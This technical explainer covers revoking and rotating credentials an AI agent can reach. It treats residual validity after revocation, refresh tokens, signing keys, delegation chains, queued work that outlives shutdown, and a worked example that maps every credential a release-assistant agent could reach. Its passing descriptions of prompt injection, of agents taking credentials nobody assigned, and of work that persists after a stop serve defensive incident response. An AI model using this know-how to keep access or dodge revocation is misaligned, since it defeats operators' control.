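# Revoking and rotating the credentials an AI agent can reach, and what rotation drills reveal

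## The credentials an AI agent can reach, and what it means to revoke or rotate them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, for example by reading files, running commands or changing records in a database. Outside systems accept the agent's requests because each one carries a credential, which is data that proves the holder may act, such as a password, an API key, a token or a certificate with its private key. If the agent misbehaves or an attacker gains control of it, its operator has to make those credentials stop working. Revocation makes a credential invalid before it expires. Rotation replaces a credential with a new one and then makes the old one invalid.

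Administrators revoked and rotated credentials long before language models existed. An agent makes the job bigger because it can often reach credentials that nobody meant to give it, and because its work may continue in other systems after its own process has stopped.

### How an agent acts on other systems

A language model produces text and cannot change anything directly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to action. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured call that names a tool and its arguments. A host program executes the call and returns the result to the model, and that result may influence the next step.

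The host normally adds the credential to the model's request. For example, if the model asks for the open issues in a code repository, the host adds a token and sends the request. The repository service checks the token but cannot tell from it whether a person, a script or a model chose the request. An attacker can therefore misuse the credential without stealing it. Instructions hidden in an email or web page that the agent reads (a prompt injection) can lead the model to write a harmful call, which the host will execute with a valid credential.

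South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that an agent is one more client program to the service that receives its requests. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a separate server provides the tools. The agent presents one credential to the MCP server, and the server presents another to the final service, such as GitHub. According to South, MCP has not fully standardised the second step, which often relies on custom code. If an operator revokes only the agent's access to the MCP server, the server's own credential remains valid.

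### The main kinds of credential

Every credential has an issuer, which creates it and can declare it invalid, and a verifier, which checks it and accepts or refuses the request. A consumer is any program, job, device or person that uses the credential. The table includes two kinds of token from OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize an application to act on their accounts without giving it their passwords.

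| Kind | What it is | Issuer | Verifier | Typical consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret string that belongs to an account | The system or directory that keeps the account | The same system, at login | A person, or a program that opens a database |
| API key | A long random string that identifies a customer or project | The service provider | The provider's programming interface (API) | A script or server that calls the service |
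| OAuth access token | A token, usually short-lived, for limited access to a user's account | An authorization server, after the user agrees | The service that holds the user's data | The application the user approved |
| OAuth refresh token | A longer-lived token that obtains new access tokens | The authorization server | The same authorization server | The application the user approved |
| Temporary cloud session | A set of keys with a fixed end time | The cloud provider, in exchange for another proof of identity | The provider's APIs | A build job or virtual machine |
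| Certificate with private key | A signed statement that ties a name to a public key, plus the matching secret key | A certificate authority | Any server that trusts the authority | A program or device that must prove its name |
| Signing key | A private key that creates tokens or certificates | Usually the issuing service, which generates its own | Every system that trusts the matching public key | The issuing service |

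API keys and most OAuth access tokens are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. A certificate is safer in transit because its holder proves possession of the private key by signing a message, without sending the key. If an agent can read the key file, that protection is lost, because anyone with a copy of the key can sign with it.

A stolen signing key is the worst case in the table. Its holder can make new valid tokens at will, so revoking existing tokens achieves little. The operator has to remove the matching public key from every system that trusts it.

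Surapani and colleagues also compare how easily operators can revoke several of these mechanisms. They rate revocation of static API keys as manual and irregular, and revocation of OAuth tokens as dependent on the deployment. They rate workload identity, which a platform gives automatically to a running program, highest because it is short-lived and rotatable. These ratings are the reviewers' judgements from the literature and don't measure how long revocation takes.

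### Five actions that people confuse

Letting a credential expire takes no work, but the credential keeps working until then. Waiting is reasonable for a cloud session with five minutes left, but a poor choice for one with eleven hours left. Many API keys and database passwords never expire. Even after an access token expires, a refresh token may still be used to get new ones.

Revoking one credential does not revoke any others, even derived credentials, which someone obtained by using it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can survive a token's revocation: derived credentials, cached authorization decisions, work that a service has already accepted, and effects that never depended on the token. The revoked token itself may also keep working for a while at verifiers that have not yet received notice of the revocation.

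A revocation can also target something narrower than a credential. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for workflows that join agents from several organisations, requires a revocation to name the single delegation it withdraws, so that an agent with another valid source of authority can keep working. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that a person should be able to end an agent's authority without closing the account on which the agent acted.

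Rotation adds a replacement, but common usage doesn't specify what happens to the old credential. MITRE's *Credential Rotation*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques, defines the practice as regularly changing or replacing credentials. Under that wording, an administrator could rotate an API key by issuing a second one and leaving the first active, and an intruder who holds the first would keep access. Here, rotation always includes invalidating the old credential. MITRE warns of inadvertent service interruption, which happens if a consumer is still using the old credential when it becomes invalid. Rotation can also leave open sessions running, because many database servers check a password only when a connection opens.

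Disabling the account has a wider effect, normally blocking new logins with any of its credentials. However, tokens may still work where a verifier accepts them without checking the account, and so may credentials that the agent created under other names. Disabling the account also stops every other program that shares it, and if the agent works through an employee's account, the employee loses access too. South recommends going further by permanently removing a compromised agent's identity and propagating the removal to all connected systems, since revoking its current credentials is not enough. Surapani and colleagues prefer to keep a record and mark the identity as suspended or retired, which preserves the audit trail.

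Stopping an agent process ends that process's calls but doesn't invalidate any credentials. Copied keys still work, and scheduled jobs and agents running elsewhere are unaffected. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two other federal agencies treat stopping an agent and revoking credentials as separate steps in the voluntary practices they published on 16 October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices as shutting down the affected agent runs, revoking the credentials the agent accessed, rebuilding compromised environments and removing any hidden way back in.

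Even several of these actions together can fail to stop what an agent has started. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the initial token, and sees the process exit. A remote worker then takes the message from the queue and completes the reservation. All three of the operator's observations were accurate, yet the agent's authority still had an effect. Shutting down the worker would be a crude remedy, because the worker may also serve a second user whose permission is still valid.

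### Assigned and reachable credentials

An assigned credential is one that the operator gave the agent for its task. A reachable credential is any that the agent could read or obtain, whether or not anyone assigned it. If the agent can read credential A and use it to obtain credential B, then B is reachable, and so is any credential the agent can obtain with B. A login to a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials centrally and supplies them to authorised programs, can make a very large number of credentials reachable in one step.

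Ordinary programs can also reach credentials that nobody assigned to them. But a program's service account usually runs fixed code against known resources, and an administrator can read the code to see what it opens. An agent chooses its steps while it runs. An agent allowed to read files might open a configuration file that holds a password, and one allowed to run commands can print its environment variables or call a cloud tool that already has a session. Surapani and colleagues cite research finding that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to the host machine, and they note that a new tool expands what an agent can do without changing its code.

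Delegation adds to the credentials an agent can reach. An agent may start sub-agents, which can have their own credentials and memories. A user who connects a mailbox adds their own credential, which may remain valid long after the task ends. Santos-Grueiro (2026) observes in *Lingering Authority* that coding agents often receive broad tool access for a whole task when only one part of the task needs that access.

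Operators can narrow the set of credentials in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which an intermediary holds the service credentials and makes requests for the agent without exposing the reusable secrets. After an incident, the operator can cut the agent's link to the intermediary and may not need to rotate the secrets, but only if the agent had no other way to reach them, such as a command line on the machine where the intermediary runs. Until the link is cut, the agent can still misuse the credentials through the intermediary.

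The federal practices refer to credentials that the agent accessed, which are fewer than those it could have reached. Revoking only the accessed credentials saves work, but it requires complete logs that the agent could not alter. Without such logs, an operator cannot rule out that the agent copied any credential it was able to read, so it is safer to revoke every credential the agent could reach.

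### The release assistant: a running example

Suppose a software company uses an agent as a release assistant. On request, it collects the latest changes, runs the tests, builds a package, uploads it to cloud storage and emails an announcement. The agent runs on a build machine shared with other jobs, where it has permission to read files and run commands, and it can reach six credentials.

| Credential | How the assistant reaches it | Assigned? | Other consumers |
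|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | The host program adds it to calls to the code-hosting service | Yes | None |
| Temporary cloud session | The cloud provider issues it to the assistant's job for one hour | Yes | None |
| Database password | It stands in a shared configuration file that the tests load | No | The company's web application and other programs that read the file |
| Supplier's API key | It is in an environment variable, for a service that scans packages for flaws | No | The scanning job |
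| Client certificate | The certificate and its private key lie on the build machine's disk, for access to an internal package registry | No | Every build job on the machine |
| User's OAuth refresh token | The release manager approved access to her mailbox, and the host program stores the token | Yes, by delegation | None |

Stopping the assistant leaves all six credentials working. The cloud session will expire within the hour, which is enough provided that nobody has used it to obtain a longer-lived credential. The company can revoke the repository token with little risk to anything else. A new database password will cut off the web application unless someone updates the application too, and a new certificate will do the same to the other build jobs unless they are updated. An outside supplier issues the supplier key, so revoking it may depend on the supplier's website or support staff.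 For the refresh token, the company must also deal with any access tokens already obtained from it. Disabling the release manager's account would lock her out of her own mail.

### The five parts of response time

Published figures on response time often start and stop the clock at different events, so it helps to divide the time into five parts.

- Detecting runs from the first harmful act, or the first exposure of a credential, until someone or some monitor notices.
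- Deciding runs until a person or an automatic rule orders the credentials withdrawn.
- Locating runs until the operator knows which credentials the agent could reach and who issues each one.
- Revoking runs until the operator has ordered each issuer to invalidate the credential, including any time spent giving legitimate consumers a new one first.
- Taking effect runs from that order until the last verifier refuses the credential. Its length is the residual validity.

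Detection and decision usually happen once per incident, while the other parts differ for each credential. The time for credential *i* is therefore

*T*(*i*) = detect + decide + locate(*i*) + revoke(*i*) + effect(*i*),

and the response as a whole lasts as long as the largest *T*(*i*). Say that the company in the example needs 50 minutes to notice a problem and 10 to decide. It finds the repository token in 5 minutes and revokes it in 2, with immediate effect, for a total of 67 minutes. It takes three hours to discover that the supplier's key was readable and five more to get the supplier to cancel it. The response then lasts nine hours, and a report that gave only the time for the repository token would put it at little more than one.

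In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article, the co-founder of a security company cites two long delays from 2026. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, which is a measure of detection time. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, an interval that includes both the time to detect the breach and whatever OpenAI did before sending the notice. Neither figure measures how long anyone took to revoke a credential.

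Preparation shortens some parts of the response more than others. Saul (2026), who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue an AI system's roles, API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident, so that responders spend less time locating them. He also advises working out beforehand what can be isolated without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing. This helps with deciding what to do, which people may do too slowly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. Even quickly isolating one machine may not contain the problem. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the same workshop that an agent with access to many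 connected services can continue unauthorised activity elsewhere.

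## How long a revoked credential can keep working

An issuer can record a revocation in well under a second, but the credential keeps working until verifiers start refusing it. The length of that delay, called the residual validity, depends mainly on how each verifier checks credentials.

### Checking with the issuer and checking alone

Some access tokens are random strings that mean nothing outside the issuer's database, so a verifier has to query the issuer to find out what a token permits. Once the issuer deletes the token's record or marks it as revoked, the next query will show that the token is invalid.

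Other access tokens are self-contained. The issuer writes the user's identity, the permitted actions and an expiry time into the token and signs the result. The verifier checks the signature with the issuer's public key and compares the expiry time with its own clock, without contacting the issuer. This makes the check fast and keeps the service running if the issuer is down, but it also means that a revocation recorded at the issuer doesn't affect the verifier's decision. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes signed tokens for groups of cooperating agents and considers revocation extremely hard or even impossible if the receiver validates everything offline.

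The release assistant's repository token is an easy case, because the code-hosting service both issues the token and checks it. If the company's login system issued the assistant a signed token that twenty internal services accept, all twenty would keep accepting it after it was revoked unless they were notified of the revocation.

### OAuth revocation, introspection and status lists

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to revoke an OAuth token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the document as RFC 7009, a Proposed Standard. The client application sends the token and proof of its identity to the authorization server. The server confirms that it issued the token to that client and then invalidates it. Servers must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended.

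The revocation request in RFC 7009 was designed mainly for tidying up, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and Lodderstedt and colleagues state that it is not generally meant as a defence against token theft. In an incident, a security team that knows an agent obtained a token but has no copy of it cannot make the request and has to use the provider's administration tools instead. The server also returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one that was never valid, so a team that mistypes the token gets no error. Even after a token is revoked, some of the provider's servers may briefly continue to accept it. RFC 7009 does not specify how the authorization server should notify services that check signed tokens without contacting it.

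*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) describes how a verifier can send a token to the authorization server to find out whether it is active. "Active" generally means that the server issued the token, nobody has revoked it and it has not expired. The reply for an inactive token should not give a reason, so a tester cannot tell from it whether the token was revoked or never existed.

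Verifiers may store the reply to avoid asking again for each request. Richer warns that a revoked token can still work while the verifier relies on a stored reply. Highly sensitive systems can turn storage off, which increases traffic. If the reply includes the token's expiry time, the verifier must not keep the reply past that time.

*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a compromise between asking the issuer about every token and not asking at all. The issuer assigns each token a position in a long list of bits, and the bit at that position shows whether the token is still valid. Verifiers download the signed list and look up the tokens they receive. At one bit each, a million tokens need 125 kilobytes before compression. Because one download covers every token on the list, the issuer doesn't learn which one a verifier is checking. By November 2026 the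 specification had reached the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before the IETF publishes a standard.

### Sending notice of a revocation

An issuer can also notify verifiers without waiting for them to ask. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) specifies how one system sends signed messages about security events to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages about sessions, including one that reports a revoked session. OpenID Foundation (2025) announced both as final specifications in September 2025, along with a third covering changes to account security.

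The announcement describes the delivery as real-time. Tulshibagwale (2025), who co-wrote CAEP and is chief technology officer of a company in this field, describes it more precisely as asynchronous in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*. The sender doesn't wait for the receiver to act, and asynchronous delivery doesn't by itself set a maximum delay. The receiver may be offline, or it may accept the message and fail to match it to a session.

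Products also need to support the same parts of the specifications. A draft interoperability profile for CAEP entered public review in July 2026. Reviewers found problems, and the working group agreed on 15 September to revise the draft and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

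The draft *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) describes how a security team can revoke tokens it has no copy of. The request identifies a user, for example by email address, and can come from an incident-management tool or the company's login provider. The authorization server must revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require a new login before it issues any more tokens. Revoking access tokens is optional, because a server may have no practical way to withdraw self-contained ones.

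The server's success code means only that revocation has begun. A server that supports SSF may send a CAEP message when it has finished, but the draft doesn't require this. The request also can't be limited to one agent. If the company used it against the release assistant, the release manager would lose every session she had with that authorization server. Parecki warns that an attacker could abuse such a powerful request to lock people out. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF. It was last revised on 24 February 2026 and expired in August without a successor.

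### A bound on residual validity

Four quantities limit how long a verifier can keep accepting a revoked token:

- *L*, the token's remaining lifetime when the operator orders the revocation.
- *c*, the clock tolerance, which is extra time a verifier allows after expiry in case its clock and the issuer's disagree.
- *d*, the delivery delay, which is the longest time the revocation takes to reach the place where the verifier gets its information.
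- *k*, the cache time, which is the longest time the verifier relies on stored information.

The verifier refuses the token as soon as it sees either that the token has expired or that someone has revoked it. Therefore

residual validity ≤ min(*L* + *c*, *d* + *k*).

If an operator revokes a 60-minute token at minute 10, a verifier that checks only the token itself and allows five minutes' tolerance after expiry can accept it for another 55 minutes. A verifier that uses introspection queries a server for the token's status. If the revocation takes 30 seconds to reach that server and the verifier caches replies for 60 seconds, the token can work for about 90 seconds after the operator revokes it. This worst case occurs when the verifier queries the server just before the revocation arrives and caches the reply "active".

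| How the verifier checks | *L* + *c* | *d* + *k* | Longest residual validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 55 minutes | No limit | 55 minutes |
| Status list, updated every 5 minutes and kept for 10 | 55 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Introspection, 30-second delivery, 60-second cache | 55 minutes | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Introspection, 30-second delivery, no cache | 55 minutes | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
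| Alone, with a new 5-minute token | 10 minutes | No limit | 10 minutes |

The last row shows that a large clock tolerance can double the life of a short-lived token, so an operator who shortens token lifetimes should also check the tolerance.

The bound covers one token at one verifier. If several verifiers accept the token, the slowest of them determines the residual validity. The bound holds only if *d* is a true maximum. If a notice gets lost, or if a verifier accepts tokens whenever it cannot reach the issuer, the token can keep working until it expires. The bound applies only to new requests, not to downloads or database connections already under way.

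These limits follow from the settings. A running service may exceed them, so the actual delay between revocation and enforcement can only be found by measuring it.

### Why an unrevoked refresh token defeats the bound

Long tasks can continue after their first access token expires, as South notes, so an agent's host program often stores a refresh token too. Suppose the operator in the example revokes only the access token, at minute 10. By minute 11:30 every verifier refuses it. At minute 12 the host program presents the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token, valid until minute 72. It can repeat this before that token expires. The 90-second bound held for the first access token but did not limit how long the agent kept its access.

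Under RFC 7009, a server that revokes a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens based on the same user approval, if it can revoke access tokens. A server that revokes an access token may also revoke the refresh token but doesn't have to. The operator should therefore start with the refresh token. But some servers replace that token every time an application uses it, so a copy found in an old log may no longer be the live one. Withdrawing the user's approval is better because it covers every token based on that approval.

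Access tokens that were already issued can keep working after the refresh token stops. If the agent obtains a new 60-minute access token just before then, a verifier that checks tokens without contacting the authorization server may accept it for another 65 minutes, including the tolerance. The operator must also add any time the refresh token's revocation takes to reach all of the authorization server's machines.

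### Temporary cloud sessions

Cloud providers often have no command to cancel a single temporary session. Administrators instead add a rule, as they can on Amazon Web Services, that denies every request from sessions issued before a chosen time. The provider still recognises the session's keys but refuses every request made with them.

Such a rule affects every session of the same role, including those of legitimate jobs. These jobs recover by obtaining a new session, which has a later issue time. The agent can do the same if it can still request sessions, so the administrator has to remove that ability too. The rule takes some time to spread through the provider's systems, so setting the cutoff slightly in the future catches sessions that the provider issues in the meantime.

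The release assistant's cloud session lasts an hour. If the company notices the problem with 50 minutes left, the rule is worth adding, because the delivery delay will normally be much shorter than that. But if the assistant has already used the session to enter a second role, the provider will check the second session against the second role's rules, so the company needs a cutoff there as well.

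### Certificates

A certificate can remain valid for a year or more, and a verifier normally checks only its signature and dates. Certificate authorities announce revocations in lists that verifiers download, and some also answer queries about individual certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). With OCSP stapling, the server that owns the certificate fetches a recent signed answer and presents it with the certificate.

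Looker and colleagues explain that they designed a new mechanism because each of these methods has drawbacks. Revocation lists scale poorly. An OCSP query reveals to a third party which website the user is visiting. Stapling avoids some of the problems but relies on less recent information.

The bound applies to certificates too. If an authority publishes a revocation list once a day and a verifier downloads it once a day on a separate schedule, a certificate revoked just after publication could keep working for almost two days. A verifier with no access to revocation information may accept the certificate until it expires, and many clients have traditionally accepted certificates when a status query got no answer. Internal servers may not check for revocation unless an administrator configures them to.

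Short lifetimes avoid this dependence. If the build machine's client certificate expired after eight hours, it would stop working then even at a registry that never checked a revocation list. However, every build job would need a reliable way to renew its certificate several times a day.

### Signing keys

Replacing a signing key invalidates every token signed with the old key once verifiers stop trusting the old public key. In a routine replacement, the issuer avoids disruption by publishing the new public key alongside the old one and signing only with the new key. It removes the old public key after the old tokens expire. With 60-minute tokens and five minutes of clock tolerance, the wait is 65 minutes.

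After a theft, the issuer has to withdraw the old public key at once, without that wait. Every legitimate consumer then needs a new token at the same time, which can overload the authorization server. One incident in July 2026 involved a forged administrator token.

Expiry gives no protection against forged tokens, since the thief writes the expiry time. Only *d* + *k* limits how long they work, where *k* is now how long verifiers keep a copy of the issuer's public keys. If verifiers refresh their copy once a day, forged tokens can work for about a day after the issuer withdraws the key. If somebody pasted the public key into a configuration file, forged tokens will work until somebody edits the file.

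Introspection will catch a forged token if the authorization server looks up each token in its own records, because it will find no entry for the forged one. But Richer also allows a server to assess a signed token by validating its signature, and a token forged with the real key would pass that check.

### Derived credentials and delegation chains

Revoking a credential disables the credentials derived from it only if the verifier also checks the original, or if the issuer recorded which credentials were derived from it and cancels them all. Otherwise each derived credential stays valid for its own remaining lifetime, and the operator has to wait for the longest to end. For example, an agent might use a one-hour cloud session to create a permanent key for another account. Neither the session's expiry nor a cutoff rule on the session's role would disable that key.

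Delegation creates similar links between agents. Subramanian and Sengupta illustrate this with a traveller who gives a coordinating agent a token with a $5,000 budget. The coordinator issues a flight agent a narrower token with a $1,500 budget, and issues others to the agents that book hotels and restaurants. Each token refers to the one above it. The traveller can stop the whole group by revoking the coordinator's token, as long as each booking service follows the references upwards and checks every link.

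Each additional link adds another check, which takes time. With four links and 25 milliseconds per check, each request would take an extra tenth of a second if the checks ran one after another. Subramanian and Sengupta consider two alternatives. One is to give every token a life of about five minutes, so that a revoked agent fails when it next tries to renew. The other is a cryptographic accumulator, a compact published value that a service can use to test whether a token is still valid, but they describe the cryptography as complex to manage. They conclude that an online check is usually worth the delay, though their paper is a design proposal and doesn't report measurements of it.

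Surapani and colleagues observe that delegation between agents can branch and merge, so the links may not form a simple chain. A sub-agent may then work under two approvals, and revoking one should stop only part of its work.

### Work that is already in a queue

The most difficult case is work that no longer needs the credential. A service may check the token only when it accepts a job. Zhu and Wang point out that the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, both treat cancellation as a request to cooperate. A cancellation confirmation through either protocol does not establish that the underlying work has stopped.

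Their September 2026 paper proposes a stricter test for a shutdown, which they call root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original source of authority, such as one user's approval. The system is quiescent for a root when nothing can carry out a new protected action on that root's authority and the system has accounted for every relevant action accepted earlier.

In the earlier example of a worker shared by two users, the queued message came from user A, whose approval has been withdrawn, while user B's approval is still valid. Leaving the worker running for B would let A's retired authority continue to act through it. Zhu and Wang therefore track which approval each piece of work relies on, in five steps:

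1. A central ledger marks A's approval as retired. The issuer can no longer create or extend any authority under it.
2. Each service that can carry out a protected action installs a fence, which is a local rule that refuses any later request relying on A's retired approval.
3. The services list their unfinished work and account for every message between them. This is necessary because two services can both report empty queues while a message is on its way from one to the other.
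4. Work that B's approval fully supports may continue, but only after the system has switched its record from A to B without changing or widening the operation.
5. A verifier combines the reports and gives a verdict.

Retiring the approval does not stop work already under way. A service may still accept that work until its fence is in place, but it must issue a receipt for each action.

The verdict is "quiescent" if the evidence is complete and nothing remains open. It is "not quiescent" if the verifier finds a specific problem, such as an open job or an unaccounted-for message. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is "indeterminate". A timeout can never change either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent". An operator who receives no answer from a provider therefore has to report the outcome as unknown, even though ordinary practice might be to assume that the work has stopped.

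Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 prepared cases. In the main comparison, a separate process had scheduled an action before anyone intervened. When the controller only sent a cancellation, the process acknowledged it, but the action still went through in both cases. Retiring the approval without a fence also let the action through in the one case that tested it. With the approval retired and the fence installed, the service refused the identical action in both cases. It also refused the action in two further cases, after a restart and when an outdated process attempted it. All 17 cases produced the expected result, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified.

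The experiment supports the claim that the fence is what blocks a late action, but it does not show how often late actions occur in real systems. The researchers chose the cases, everything ran locally, and the protected actions were harmless records. They analysed token revocation and process exit only on paper and did not run them as comparisons.

The guarantee also depends on the demanding assumption that the system has a register of every service, queue and connection through which the retired approval could act. If a registered provider can't list its unfinished work or install a fence, the verdict is "indeterminate", which is safe. But if a path is missing from the register, the verifier won't check it and could declare the system quiescent while work continues there. Zhu and Wang exclude such paths from their proof. The release assistant could easily have this gap, because a register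 based on its assigned credentials would omit the database password, the supplier's key and the client certificate.

### The costs of short lifetimes and use limits

Short lifetimes limit how long a revoked credential keeps working even if every revocation notice fails to arrive, and the verifier needs only a clock to enforce them. But they put more load on the issuer. A thousand agents make about 1,000 renewal requests an hour with 60-minute tokens and about 12,000 with five-minute tokens.

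Shorter token lifetimes also make the issuer's availability more important. If the issuer is down for 15 minutes and expiry times are evenly spread, about a quarter of the agents with 60-minute tokens will need a renewal during the outage and fail to get one. With five-minute tokens, every agent will need a renewal during the outage and fail to get one.

Online checks depend on the issuer even more directly. Without a cache, every request fails as soon as the issuer becomes unreachable, unless the verifier accepts tokens it cannot check. Accepting them keeps the service running but also lets in revoked tokens, and an attacker could exploit this by blocking the connection to the issuer. A service that only displays public documents might reasonably take that risk, but one that makes payments or deletes data should reject any token it cannot check.

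An issuer can also limit how many times a token works. This caps the number of harmful actions, which may matter more than how long the token lasts if an agent can send hundreds of requests a minute, but one request may be enough to delete a database. The limit also holds only if the services that accept the token share a count. If the flight agent in the travel example presented its $1,500 token to three airlines that share no running total, it could reserve up to $4,500 in tickets. A shared count requires an online check for each use, which brings back the delay and the dependence on the issuer that self-contained tokens were meant to avoid.

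Single-use tokens also complicate retries. If the network loses the reply to a payment request, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through, and its token has already been used. Trying again with a new token may repeat the payment, unless the service can recognise the second request as a duplicate.

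## Finding every credential an agent can reach

An operator can only revoke credentials it knows about. Responders therefore need an inventory of the organisation's credentials and what depends on them, and a way to work out which ones the agent could have obtained. Building the inventory during an incident is slow because different teams and companies run the systems that hold the information.

### Four sources for the inventory

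Issuers are the natural place to start, because a cloud provider, code-hosting service or database can usually list the keys and accounts it has created, often with the date each was last used. These lists are the best evidence of which credentials are live. However, an issuer has no record of where people have copied a key, and it may not know which program uses it. This approach also misses issuers the company doesn't know about, such as an outside service where an employee opened an account with a personal email address.

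Secrets managers and configuration files show where credentials should be and which programs may fetch them. They don't show credentials that developers stored elsewhere, or where a credential goes after a program fetches it. For example, a secrets manager may log that a build job fetched a payment key at 9:00, but not that the job then wrote the key to a file.

Scanning software finds unrecorded copies of credentials by searching code, file systems, chat messages and build logs for strings that look like credentials. AI agents have given it more places to search. If a developer using Anthropic's Claude Code approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. According to GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, the security company Apiiro reported in November 2026 that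 it had found 104,185 copies of this file in public repositories. About 1% (1,122) held at least one secret. Hundreds more secrets survived only in the repositories' history, in files that developers had since deleted, so a scan of current files would miss them.

Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, agent memory files and deployment notes. Common scanners often missed passwords in saved commands because these tools look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, and a password can be an ordinary word. Radware's *The New .env* describes a search of the instruction files developers write for coding agents, which found live passwords or access keys in hundreds of public projects.

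A scan also covers only the places someone chose to search. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports on images from more than 300 organisations. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories employees created under their own usernames. At one manufacturer, the agent ran on an employee's laptop and posted images to the employee's personal account, where the security team did not spot the leak. The report concerns billing records and unreleased product features, not credentials, but a scan limited to company repositories would miss a key posted in the same way.

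Authentication logs show which credentials are in use, including by programs that nobody listed. They usually record the credential, time and network address of each request. A credential appears only if it was used during the period the logs cover. If a company keeps logs for 90 days, a key that one job uses once a year will be missing from them for about nine months of the year. If ten jobs on one machine share a key, the log may show a single address for all of them. Vendors may also hold some of the logs, and the opinion article in TechRadar advises companies to find out which audit logs those are.

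### Reconciling the sources

To compare the sources, responders have to recognise the same credential in each one. This can be hard because many issuers display a secret only once and afterwards identify it by a name or its first few characters. Software can compute a fingerprint of every secret that a scan finds, and copies of the same secret will have the same fingerprint. The inventory can then store fingerprints instead of secrets, so that an agent that reads it doesn't obtain every credential listed.

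The mismatches between sources are often more useful than the matches:

- An issuer lists a live credential that has no known owner. It may be a leftover, or a yearly job may depend on it.
- The logs show successful use of a credential by a program that appears in no record. The user is either a hidden dependency or an intruder.
- A scan finds a secret that no known issuer lists. The secret may be dead, or the company may have overlooked an issuer.
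- A secrets manager holds a credential that its issuer no longer recognises. The entry is out of date, and any program that still fetches it is probably failing.

The release assistant's company might have a record of only one API key for its package-scanning service, while the service's supplier lists two live keys. If the supplier's logs show requests with the second key at 2:00 every night, an unrecorded job probably uses it. Someone should find that job before revoking the key, unless there are signs of an attack.

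GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding exposed secrets, describes how credentials without owners survive for years. Teams know they should remove these credentials but fear that an important system still depends on them. The person who created a credential may have left, so the inventory needs to name someone who can currently decide whether to remove it.

### From a list to a reachability graph

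A finished inventory may contain thousands of credentials, and an agent can normally reach only some of them. A reachability graph identifies which ones. Its points are credentials and the places that can hold them, such as files, machines, databases and mailboxes. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can obtain the second. Responders build the graph in four steps:

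1. Start with the agent's runtime, meaning the machine, account and tools through which it acts.
2. Add everything the agent can read there, including files and environment variables.
3. For each credential found, add the places and further credentials that it unlocks.
4. Repeat step 3 for every new item until a full pass adds nothing.

If *R*₀ is the set of items that the agent can read at the start, and *U*(*R*) is everything that the items in a set *R* unlock, each pass computes

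*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ *U*(*R*ₙ).

The process ends when *R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ. It always ends, because an organisation has a finite number of credentials and places. A permission to create new keys counts as one item, however many keys the agent could create with it.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish between a delegation graph, which records who gave authority to whom, and a provenance graph, which records where information came from and where it can flow. A search for reachable credentials has to follow both kinds of link. A delegation graph of the release assistant would omit the database password, because nobody delegated it.

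The assistant began with six credentials. Suppose the shared configuration file with the database password also contains the web application's login to the secrets manager and a key for the company's email-sending service. The tests need only the password, but the assistant can read the whole file.

| Pass | What the responders examine | New credentials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Everything the assistant's runtime can read or use | The original six, the email-service key and the secrets-manager login | 8 |
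| 1 | The secrets-manager login | A payment provider's API key and a key to backup storage | 10 |
| 1 | The database password | A partner company's access token, which the web application keeps in a table | 11 |
| 2 | The backup storage key | The database administrator's password, in an old copy of a server's disk | 12 |
| 3 | The administrator's password and the other new credentials | None | 12 |

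The number of credentials has doubled, and none of the six additions appear in the assistant's own settings. The old disk copy is the easiest to overlook. The administrator's password in it may be long gone from the live server, but it is still a reachable credential if nobody has changed it.

The table covers only credentials the assistant could obtain by reading, but write access can expose others. If the repository token allows the assistant to change a build script, the next job that runs the script could print credentials that the assistant cannot read itself. The release manager's mailbox is another route, because many websites send password-reset links by email. The assistant may be able to get into her account at the package-scanning supplier this way, even if her password for it isn't written down anywhere.

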